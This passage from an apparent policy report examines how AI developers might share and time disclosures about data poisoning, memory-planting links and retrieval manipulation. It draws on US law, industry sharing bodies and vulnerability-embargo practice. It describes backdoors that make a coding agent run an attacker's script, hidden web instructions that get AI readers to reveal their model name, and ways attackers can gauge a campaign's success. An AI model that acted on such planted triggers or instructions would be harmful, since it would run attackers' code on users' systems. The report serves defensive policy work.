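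It is hard to say how much damage the uncertainty has done. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call there hadn't been "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. AI developers would be among these new organisations.

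### Whether a planted page is a threat indicator

The Act's protections apply only to information that meets its definitions, which Congress wrote with hacking in mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information needed to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, or any other attribute of a "cybersecurity threat". The address of a planted page or a phrase that recurs across planted documents could be such an attribute. So the dispute is about whether planting such material is a cybersecurity threat.

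A cybersecurity threat is an action that "may result in an unauthorized effort" to undermine, for example, the integrity or confidentiality of an information system or its contents. Because of the word "may", an attempt can count even if it fails. This threshold is far lower than the ones in the state AI laws. But the definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects or that only break a consumer product's terms of service.

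The poison in scenario C fits best, at least if it resembles the backdoor Hu and colleagues built, which made an agent download and run an attacker's script. As with the SEC rule, a developer whose own crawler fetched the documents may struggle to show that anyone did anything unauthorised to it. But running a stranger's script on a customer's computer is plainly unauthorised. An indicator can also describe "malicious cyber command and control", which the Act defines to include methods for the unauthorised remote use of a system.

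Scenario A, in which businesses hide memory prompts in links, is less clear. An indicator can describe a method of tricking a legitimate user into "unwittingly" enabling the defeat of a security control, and a buyer who clicks "Summarize with AI" is unwitting. But an assistant that saves whatever its user asks may have no security control to defeat. The business could also argue that its link is advertising, which gets some First Amendment protection, or that it violated at most the assistant's terms of service.

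A state-linked propaganda network, as in scenario B, fits worst. The First Amendment protects most political speech, including much that is false. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a site run from Crimea might not be protected, but an American blogger who republished the same article would be. An assistant that searches the open web and quotes what it finds is also working as intended, so it is hard to identify an attack on its integrity.

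Developers may still share information that falls outside the definition, because the Act doesn't restrict sharing that was already lawful, but they would lose the Act's protections. The antitrust risk of sharing a plain list of domains is probably small. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to concern them. The risk grows if developers agree on what to do with the list. If three of them jointly decided to drop a news site from their assistants' search results, its owner could call that a boycott, which the Act expressly doesn't permit. Each developer would be safer deciding on its own how to use the list.

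Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but wanted Congress to add others, for instance on copying models through distillation. Banerjee and Aarne are less optimistic, writing that antitrust safe harbours do not necessarily protect information about data poisoning. The three scenarios are compatible with both views, since a lawyer could defend sharing the backdoor's indicators with some confidence but would have trouble defending the sharing of a propaganda network's indicators.

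### What AI developers already share

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories of information:

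- vulnerabilities in models, with data poisoning as one of the examples
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, including the actors and indicators involved
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

The agreement clearly covers the poisoning in scenario C. An influence campaign that only uses retrieval might count as an attempt to manipulate a model, but the Forum deliberately keeps its scope narrow, focusing on the most serious risks. A member could reasonably decide that the agreement doesn't cover a brand planted in an assistant's memory.

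The Frontier Model Forum has disclosed little about how well the agreement works. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety rules), and that this had helped them improve their systems. It gave no number of reports and no example of a poisoning case, so it is unclear how many poisoning cases, if any, members have exchanged.

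AI developers' response to distillation is the best evidence that competitors will cooperate against a common enemy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese companies copying their models this way, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the matter. Yet two months later, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that antitrust constraints had prevented even basic industry conversations about countering the practice, according to Legis1's summary of his testimony. Perhaps the companies felt able to share signs of an attack but not to plan a joint response. In July, nine House members from both parties co-sponsored a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier model risks, according to AIP's *Collaboration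 on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

Companies can also tell the government. In January 2025, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a voluntary guide to reporting attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. In it, CISA lists model poisoning among the threats, gives companies checklists of what to send and asks them to choose a traffic-light marking. The guide relies on the 2015 Act for legal protection, so it would be weaker if the Act lapsed. CISA has lost staff and money, and Daniel told Roll Call that the agency now sends fewer alerts. A developer might therefore get less back for its report than it would have in 2025.

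The White House set up two other bodies in 2026, but neither focuses on poisoning. In July, it launched a group for AI developers and essential services to share information about software flaws that AI systems discover, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Although the group could alert a hospital to a flaw in its software, it was not designed for warning developers such as OpenAI about planted documents.

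In October, President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA had no visible role in it, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). One of its three subcommittees handles incident reporting and response. At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). They also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information, which could cover poisoning. The task force adopted no rule or legal protection.

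On 7 December, the White House told regulators to review their policies and encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Regulators can make reporting less risky by promising not to punish it, but they can't replace the Act's protection against private lawsuits, which only Congress can renew.

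### Proposals for an AI centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by DHS. It would promote sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne object that this design would serve the industries that use AI but leave out the companies that develop it. A hospital could learn that an AI tool had behaved oddly, but it has no access to the training data, where the cause might lie.

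One proposed AI-ISAC would bring together five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four data-centre operators and four US government bodies (the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the office that coordinates intelligence). Companies would share incident reports, technical details of new kinds of attack and early signs of coordinated campaigns. The government would share profiles of attackers, evidence linking attacks to particular adversaries, details of unpublished software flaws that affect AI companies, and alerts about operations in progress. The centre would cover poisoning as well as conventional hacking.

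The hardest part of investigating planted web pages is finding out who published them, and this exchange would help with that. An intelligence agency might recognise the operators from other work, but it can't see which pages entered a model's training data unless the developer tells it.

Banerjee and Aarne also want DHS to create a safe harbour for sharing information about attacks on models, and to make clear that such information isn't competitively sensitive. That would reassure companies, but a department can't exempt anyone from antitrust law, and a competitor or website owner could still sue. Congress would have to provide the exemption by updating the 2015 Act or passing a separate law, such as the bill introduced in July.

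Their list of members also leaves out Common Crawl, Wikipedia and Hugging Face, which could remove a planted document once for everyone who copies data from them. It omits smaller developers and foreign ones such as Mistral as well.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, has suggested another way to bring developers in, by making AI the 17th official critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that this status brings services such as tailored, real-time threat intelligence. The designation would also make the Action Plan's centre cover AI companies without any change to the plan's wording. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson to expect agencies to fight over which one takes the lead.

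| Channel | Participants | Poisoning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers | Covered | Signed March 2025, in use |
| CISA's playbook | CISA and any company that volunteers | Covered | Published January 2025 |
| White House coordination group | AI developers and essential services | Not its purpose | Launched July 2026 |
| White House task force | Federal officials, working with industry | Possible under future standards | Began work in autumn 2026 |
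| Action Plan's AI-ISAC | Critical infrastructure sectors | Unclear | Proposed July 2025 |
| Banerjee and Aarne's AI-ISAC | Developers, data centres, security agencies | Covered | Proposed 2026 |

### Free riding

Members of any sharing group have a reason to take information without contributing any, which economists call free riding. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models this problem. In the model, companies that receive information from others spend less on their own security. This can be efficient, since two companies needn't pay for the same discovery, but overall security can fall as well as rise. Unless something rewards contributors, each company tries to use the others' work while withholding its own. An AI developer that expects Google to find the poison may likewise stop searching for it.

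Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), which modelled companies that compete for customers. In their model, sharing security information and spending on security reinforce each other. The benefits are greatest for large companies and in industries where customers can easily switch between products, and both conditions apply to the leading AI developers.

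The hopeful model fits poisoning if news of one poisoned chatbot makes people distrust all chatbots, because each developer then gains by protecting the others. If people switch to a competitor instead, a developer could profit from keeping a warning to itself. Neither pair of predictions comes from data on real companies, so the record of actual programmes matters more.

The government's main programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, has a poor record. DHS created it under the 2015 Act to exchange indicators by computer. In June 2018, the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 companies and other non-federal organisations were receiving indicators, but only six were contributing any. The department's inspector general later found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, partly because a federal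 agency that had been a major contributor stopped sharing over security concerns.

These figures show that legal protection alone doesn't make companies contribute. They don't prove that the 2015 Act failed, because companies may have been sharing more through ISACs and private groups, which the Act also protects.

The Act makes it harder to prevent companies from free riding on the government. It bars federal agencies from requiring companies to provide information, and from withholding indicators from a company because it provides none. This keeps sharing voluntary, but it also lets companies receive indicators without contributing anything. Private groups can be stricter. The Cyber Threat Alliance, for example, requires its members to contribute intelligence.

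In the payoff example, suppose a confidential report costs a developer $1 million in staff time and leads to no lawsuits or lost customers. Each of the four developers discovers one campaign a year, and each warning saves every other developer $5 million. Each member of the group therefore spends $1 million a year and saves $15 million from the other three members' warnings (3 × $5 million).

A member that hides its own discovery saves the $1 million. If the group catches it and expels it for a year, it loses the $15 million. Hiding stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds:

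1 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.07, or about 7%

A closed group can expel members that don't share their findings, whereas a developer that publishes a report can't stop silent competitors from reading it. This makes a closed group better at rewarding contributors. Withholding is hard to detect, though, because a member that is hiding something looks the same as one that has found nothing. The others might catch that member only if they reported the same poison and then learned that it had removed the documents months earlier. Four developers that crawl the same web have some chance of noticing this, but it would be much harder in a group with hundreds of members.

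### Confidential sharing as a substitute for publication

Confidential sharing is faster than publication because a developer can send a warning before it has all the facts. It can pass on a list of suspicious domains the day it finds them, with a note that some may be harmless, and the other developers can check them. Publishing the same list may ruin an innocent business if one domain is wrong. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told lawmakers that the industry needs "good and quick and sensitive channels" for new information about AI threats, both between companies and to the government, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

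A closed group also allows franker reports. In scenario C, other developers can search their data much more easily if they know the exact trigger, which would be reckless to publish while the poisoned model is in use. The first developer can also admit that its filters missed the documents and explain why. It would be less candid if a regulator were listening. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing group triggers a legal duty to report. This is plausible, though such duties would bind the Forum's own members.

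The first drawback is that users may not be warned. If the developers in scenario C warn each other and clean their next models, a bank that used the poisoned model still doesn't know that it should recheck its code. The Forum's agreement may make it harder to warn the bank. Members can use shared information only for nine purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and detecting threats, and telling customers isn't one of them. So a developer that learned about the poison from a competitor could repair its own model, but might need the competitor's permission before explaining the repair to the bank. The competitor could refuse indefinitely unless the restriction has an end date, as an embargo does.

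Developers outside the group get no warning either. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are not among the Forum's six participants, and neither are the universities that train small models on public data. They may hold the same poisoned documents and have fewer people to search for them. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier companies, which would help. But every new member could leak the information, and some companies probably won't be invited. American developers accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying their models, so they would be very unlikely to tell either company in detail how their filters work. People who use those companies' models would remain exposed.

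Independent researchers lose the chance to check the developers' conclusions. Suppose the Forum's members had privately compared their retrieval logs in 2025 and agreed that data voids, not deliberate grooming, explained the citations of the Pravda network. Outside researchers would have kept arguing about the cause from link counts. They couldn't have found out whether the members were wrong or had favoured an explanation that cleared their own search tools.

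Sharing information about political content with the government carries a further risk. Paul's objection to the 2015 Act grew out of contacts between federal officials and social media companies. Critics would have little reason to object to a centre that helped AI developers detect backdoors. But if intelligence agencies sent the same developers a secret list of political websites to distrust, users could not find out why their assistants had stopped citing those sites, and the sites' owners could not contest the list. Confidentiality therefore makes the most sense for malicious code, where publishing a trigger could do immediate damage, and the least sense for propaganda, where the pages are already public and the public has an interest in knowing who decides what an assistant may cite.

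## Timing disclosure when others must fix something first

A developer that warns others in confidence still has to decide when to go public. Software companies have dealt with this problem for decades. Criminals can exploit a flaw that is published before the maker has repaired it, but the maker has little reason to hurry if nobody will ever publish it. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo. The practice developed for mistakes in code, and planted training data differs from such mistakes in ways that affect how long the embargo should last.

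### From report to publication

Suppose that a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, calls the browser's maker the vendor and anyone who has to install the fix a deployer. A typical case goes like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor. If the researcher is inexperienced, or the flaw affects many companies, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can take over.
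2. The vendor confirms the flaw and agrees on an embargo date with the researcher or coordinator.
3. The vendor develops and tests a fix, while the coordinator helps warn other companies whose products contain the same code.
4. The vendor releases the fix.
5. The researcher, vendor or coordinator publishes a notice that describes the flaw and tells deployers what to install.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the publication date at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It thinks 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help.

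Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A vendor that has nearly finished can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is 7 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, encourages an embargo rather than a fixed number of days, according to PortSwigger.

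Google Project Zero (2019) explains why the team insists on a disclosure deadline. Its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose when to disclose flaws. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Meanwhile, attackers were finding many of the same flaws on their own, so users were exposed to attacks that nobody had warned them about.

### Cases with many vendors

An embargo is more likely to fail when more companies know the secret. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* therefore recommends considering shorter embargoes for larger cases. To illustrate, suppose that each company has a 2% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

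- with 6 companies, 1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%
- with 50 companies, 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Telling fewer companies reduces this risk but leaves the others exposed. Google Project Zero normally tells only the vendor responsible for the fix. It has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can help solve the problem, and sometimes power companies or other critical services it believes are at risk. Neither approach reaches companies that aren't known to use the faulty code. CERT/CC treats such cases as a reason to publish sooner, because a public notice may be the only way these companies find out.

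Project Zero had made exceptions to its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025. The longest embargo, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Even then, press reports forced the companies to publish about a week earlier than planned.

Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also tried announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a fix doesn't protect anyone while it is passing from one company to the next, for example from a chip maker to a phone maker. An early notice can prompt the second company to ask for it. This delay is hard to measure. *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 flaws reported in 2026 that vendors had fixed or otherwise closed by 3 November. For 46 of them, the team didn't know when the first user's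 device received a fix.

### Whether the threat of publication speeds up fixes

The best-known study of this question, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), found that publishing a flaw makes vendors release fixes faster. The study used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, to compare how quickly vendors released fixes before and after a flaw became public. It estimated that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a fix on any one day while the flaw was secret, publication would raise that chance to about 2.5% and shorten the average wait from 100 days to 40.

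The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) later reanalysed the team's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. Vendors had fixed privately reported flaws sooner than public ones, possibly because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. But in the blog's analysis, which controlled for severity, year and type of vendor, private reporting made fixes take 35% longer, or 63% longer in a revised version.

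However, the blog's interpretation of its own result seems to be backwards. The analysis used a Cox model, which estimates how likely an event, here the release of a fix, is at each moment. A positive coefficient therefore means a faster fix, and the average coefficient for private reporting was positive. The coefficient for severity was also positive, which fits the blog's statement that vendors deal with severe flaws first. Read this way, the reanalysis is evidence against the idea that publication speeds up fixes, but the evidence is weak because the model explained little of the variation. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the figure from Arora and colleagues suggests.

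That study also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to work before anything becomes public. Project Zero's records are more relevant to the threat of publication. From February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension, to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the extension. They missed the deadline for only 60. The fixes made during the extension suggest that vendors work towards the date. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

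Those records have no comparison group, so the vendors might have become faster anyway. The team also understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the improvement may have come from neglecting other flaws.

### The 2023 warning about web-scale datasets

Coordinated disclosure has already dealt with one problem in training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied 10 image datasets that consist mainly of web addresses. Each developer downloads the images itself, but the image at an address can change after the dataset's maintainer has checked it, so a developer may train on something the maintainer never saw. They also found that the periodic copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training can preserve vandalism that editors remove soon afterwards.

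Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all 10 datasets. They also warned researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, who acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Each warning included a proposed fix. Carlini's team asked the dataset maintainers to publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every image so that a download program could discard any image that had changed. The maintainers of six datasets did so. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download program, which had made about three quarters of the requests they observed.

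For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back for a day so trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of vandalism within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. The paper does not report that Wikimedia adopted either suggestion.

The results since then have been mixed. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes. Private warnings to existing maintainers could not have solved the problem for future datasets, and publication evidently did not persuade everyone who built those datasets to include hashes.

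Hash checks also reject harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available. And hashes cannot repair a model that has already trained on a changed image.

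An embargo suited this case because it could keep the weakness from attackers. Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had exploited it and found none. They were also outsiders who could publish whether or not the maintainers acted. A developer that discovers a real campaign in its own data is in a different position.

### How a poisoning campaign differs

Usually, the developer both finds the poisoning and has to fix it, so nobody else sets a deadline. A developer could call its silence an embargo and extend it indefinitely. Google Project Zero offers a partial solution, because it also reports flaws in Google's own products. On 3 November 2026, it listed six flaws from that year that were past their deadlines and still unfixed, five of them in Google's Android or Pixel products. The deadlines hadn't got the flaws fixed on time, but anyone could see that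 Google was late. An AI developer could likewise promise to publish every serious case of poisoning within a set number of days. It could also tell a coordinator on the day it finds the poisoning, and authorise the coordinator to publish if the developer misses the date.

An embargo protects users from attackers who haven't discovered a flaw, but whoever planted poison already knows about it. According to CERT/CC, evidence that attackers are using a flaw makes its embargo "effectively moot", and everyone involved should be ready to publish whatever advice they have. If planting poison counted as using the flaw, developers could never justify an embargo on poisoning.

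A planted backdoor may not have harmed anyone yet. Until someone uses the trigger, secrecy keeps it from other criminals who might try it and gives the developer time to save evidence before the attacker learns of the discovery and deletes it. Delaying disclosure is therefore easiest to defend after a model has ingested the planted material but before users are affected. Once the material changes the answers people receive, a developer that waits is withholding a warning about ongoing harm.

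The same poisoned documents may also be in other developers' data. A code host can delete the planted files, but every developer that copied them has to search its own data. Faulty code shared by many products is easier to fix, because its original author can often write one fix for all of them. The developer that finds the poison also won't know everyone who copied it, which favours a short embargo by CERT/CC's reasoning about unknown companies.

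An outsider who reports poisoning to one developer can't assume that others will hear about it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws rarely coordinate with others affected, which delays repairs. Even direct warnings may not be enough. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that invisible characters could disrupt their language models, and most did not fix the problem at the time.

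### What developers can fix quickly

An embargo usually ends when a fix is ready, but Piao and colleagues say it is an open question whether models can be "patched". Developers can quickly change the software around a model, but changing what the model has learned takes much longer. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Block a website from the assistant's searches | Hours | The same text on other websites |
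| Delete planted memories | Hours to days | Decisions users have already made |
| Withdraw the model and return users to an older one | Hours to days | Copies of the model that others have downloaded |
| Filter the trigger out of requests, or the attacker's command out of answers | Days | The backdoor, and any variants the filter misses |
| Train the model further on clean data | Weeks | Possibly the backdoor, which survived clean post-training in the experiment by Hu and colleagues |
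| Retrain the model without the planted documents | Months | Any planted documents the developer didn't recognise |

Unlike a browser maker, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can switch every user to an older model at once, without anyone having to install anything. The older model may be less capable, and it may contain the same poison if it was trained on the same data, so the developer has to check it first.

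Developers that release their models for download can't delete other people's copies or install filters on other people's computers. A public warning is a large part of the fix for these models because it may be the only thing that gets users to stop running the poisoned version.

In either case, the embargo shouldn't last until the developer has retrained the model. Customers could go six months without being told, and they might keep using code the poisoned model wrote. The developer should publish once it has filtered or withdrawn the model and other developers have had a reasonable chance to do the same.

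### A timeline for scenario C

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, a developer finds 400 planted documents in the training data of a coding model that runs only on its own servers. The documents all contain the same odd phrase followed by the same command. Nothing in the developer's logs suggests that anyone has used the trigger. It could follow this timeline:

| Date | Day | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
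| 1 March | 0 | Saves the documents and logs, asks the code host to keep copies and take down the files, and sets 15 April as the publication date |
| 3 March | 2 | Filters out the trigger and the command, and sends text patterns to other developers under an embargo with the same end date |
| 8 March | 7 | Confirms the backdoor in tests, withdraws the model, and announces that it is investigating tampering and will publish by 15 April |
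| 15 March | 14 | Tells customers which dates and kinds of code to recheck |
| 15 April | 45 | Publishes an account of the attack without the trigger |
| 30 May | 90 | Publishes an update on what other developers found and which models remain affected |

The 45-day limit matches CERT/CC's. Project Zero's 90 days would be harder to justify, because filtering or withdrawing a model takes days and many companies would have to keep the secret. The 45 days also leave time to establish what the backdoor did and to avoid accusing the wrong people. The dates don't override the law. If the poison counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer that had signed the Code would have to report it to the AI Office by 6 March.

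Whoever poisoned this model would probably guess from the 8 March announcement what the developer had found, and might hurry to use the backdoor in a competitor's model. The announcement could have this effect even if Google Project Zero is right that naming a product with an unfixed flaw doesn't help attackers much, because all complex software has flaws. To reduce this risk, the competitors get the text patterns five days before the announcement. If several of them confirm the poison and can't filter it out in that time, the developer could delay the announcement by a few days and tell customers privately that it had withdrawn the model over a security concern.

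The clearest reason to end the embargo early would be evidence that someone had used the trigger. Suppose that on 22 March, another developer discovers that an attacker has used it to make a customer's agent run the attacker's script. Both developers should warn the public that day. They could name the affected models, tell customers to stop agents from running downloaded scripts, and explain how to check whether any agent has already run one. They should publish a fuller account by 29 March, in line with Project Zero's seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are exploiting. If the first developer had found such evidence on 1 March, it should have warned customers immediately instead of starting an embargo.

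A press report about the attack would end the embargo too, because the attacker could read it. If another company found the same documents independently, the developers could keep the embargo but bring the disclosure date forward. CERT/CC recommends considering this after a second report, which suggests that the flaw is easy to find.

A competitor might instead ask for more time. The developer could follow Project Zero's rule and allow 14 extra days if the competitor has a definite date for filtering or withdrawing its model. The developer shouldn't wait for retraining, because the competitor can withdraw its model in the meantime and its customers need to know which code to recheck.

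### Faster timelines for scenarios A and B

In scenario A, where companies use links to plant memories in assistants, waiting to disclose has little benefit because anyone can already see the links. A developer that discovered the practice on 1 March could by 3 March stop its assistant from saving instructions that arrive through links, and by 5 March publish an account and show affected users where to find the planted memories. Confirming which companies were responsible might take longer, so the developer could describe the trick first and name them later.

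An embargo would make sense if the investigation revealed a more serious flaw. In Microsoft's hypothetical case, a poisoned memory causes an assistant to send a user's schedule to an attacker. If links could cause the same leak in several assistants and criminals hadn't noticed, the developers could fix the flaw under an ordinary embargo before publishing it. They could warn users about the marketing links in the meantime.

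In scenario B, an assistant cites a state-linked network whose pages are already public. The developer needs time to check the facts, but nobody else has to fix anything before the developer publishes. On 1 March, it could save its search logs, then rerun the affected questions with and without the network's pages. By 8 March, it could publish which websites the assistant cited, on which topics and in which languages, and whether removing them changed the answers. It could name the network's operator later, if the evidence was good enough. If the network had exploited a weakness in how the assistant ranks pages, the developer could withhold that detail until it had fixed the weakness.

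An election would justify publishing even sooner. If people were voting on 7 March, a complete report on 8 March would come too late to help them. The developer could tell users on 3 March that its assistant had been citing the network on election topics, and add that it did not yet know who was behind the pages or whether the pages had changed any answers.

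## Deciding how much detail attackers should be able to read

Once a developer has chosen a publication date, it has to decide what to put in the report. The readers will include the people who ran the campaign and others who might copy it. Some details help defenders a lot and attackers hardly at all, and others do the reverse, so the developer can decide about each one separately.

### What an attacker could learn

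A report on a campaign could tell an attacker five things:

- **That the developer noticed.** The attacker may abandon the websites involved, delete evidence or hurry to use a backdoor before it stops working.
- **What gave the campaign away.** If the developer explains that it recognised the planted pages by a phrase they shared, the next batch won't share one.
- **What got through.** Pages that passed the filters are templates for the next attempt.
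- **How much the answers changed.** This tells the attacker whether the campaign was worth its cost.
- **That the method exists.** The original attacker knows this already, but other people may not.

A developer can rarely hide from attackers that it has noticed an attack. They can see, without reading a report, that an assistant has suddenly stopped citing a website or that a company has withdrawn a model.

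Attackers can use even a simple count to work out how much a developer missed, because only they know how much material there was. Suppose a developer reports finding 40,000 pages from a network that published 50,000. The network's operators can conclude that the developer missed 10,000. If the report also lists the websites, they know which 10,000. Rounding the figure to "tens of thousands" would inform the public nearly as well and prevent the operators from calculating how many pages were missed.

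Confirmation that an attack changed a model's answers may be the most useful detail to an attacker who can't measure this independently. Some attackers can, at least in part. Someone who publishes pages for retrieval can ask the assistant a question and see whether it cites them. Someone who plants memories through links can click one from their own account, though they can't see what happened in other people's. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of instructions to AI hidden in web pages, includes an instruction for any AI reading the page to request a second page and include its model name and the answer to a sum in the request. Whoever ran the server could see which models had followed the instruction. The purpose was apparently to identify bots, but an attacker could use the same method to test an attack.

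These tricks don't work for opinions planted in training data. The attacker would have to wait months for a new model and then compare it with an otherwise identical model that wasn't trained on the material, and only the developer could build that second model. Someone who planted a backdoor can test it by typing the trigger into the finished model, but if nothing happens, they can't tell whether a filter removed the documents or later training erased the behaviour.

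The following numbers illustrate what such an attacker would gain from a report. A propagandist can afford 10,000 pages a year and has two ways of writing them. One changes 50 answers per 1,000 pages and the other changes 5, but the propagandist doesn't know which is which and splits the pages evenly:

5 × 50 + 5 × 5 = 275 answers changed

If a report reveals which style worked, the same budget changes 10 × 50 = 500 answers, an increase of 82%.

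Users also need to know about effects, because otherwise they can't tell which answers to recheck. But they need to know the topic, the dates and what the answers got wrong, while the propagandist wants to know which pages caused the errors. A developer can announce that its assistant gave false answers about a candidate for two weeks without identifying the style of page that produced them.

### Two theories of when disclosure helps

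Many computer security experts believe there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that hiding how a system works won't protect it. Military planners tend to believe the opposite, as in the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when each side is right. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which gives four cases:

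| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: publishing makes little difference | Military: keep it secret |

Computer security often falls under "open source" because hackers can easily attack the same program again and again. Secrecy works best against a first attack and weakens as attackers learn from their attempts. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a security blog's review of a draft, notes that Swire uses the variable L for how much an attacker learns from each attack.

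By this reasoning, secrecy protects training data better than it protects retrieval. An attacker who targets retrieval can try a new page every day and check the assistant's answer each time, and so will learn a good deal about how the assistant ranks pages even if the developer publishes nothing. An attacker who targets training data gets perhaps a few attempts a year, one for each new model, and learns little from any of them. A developer therefore has more reason to keep its training filters secret than to hide which websites its assistant cited.

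Swire also argues that disclosure helps defenders most when they are numerous, can't be informed without also informing attackers, and can't be ordered to act. The users of an AI assistant fit this description well, but the large developers don't, because they are few and can warn each other privately. Swire counts secret surveillance among the cases where secrecy may improve security, so a developer that monitors a forum where attackers make plans has good reason to keep the monitoring secret.

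One reader, Byrden (2004), argued in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* that it is an "unhelpful oversimplification" to assume that disclosure would cover every last detail. The objection is useful here because different parts of one poisoning report can belong in different cells of the table. For example, advice on deleting a planted memory belongs under "open source", while a list of text patterns belongs under "information sharing".

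Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that lessons about openness from software may not apply to AI. They were responding to a debate about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the staged release argued, as software researchers often do, that attackers would build such a model anyway and that openness would help defenders prepare.

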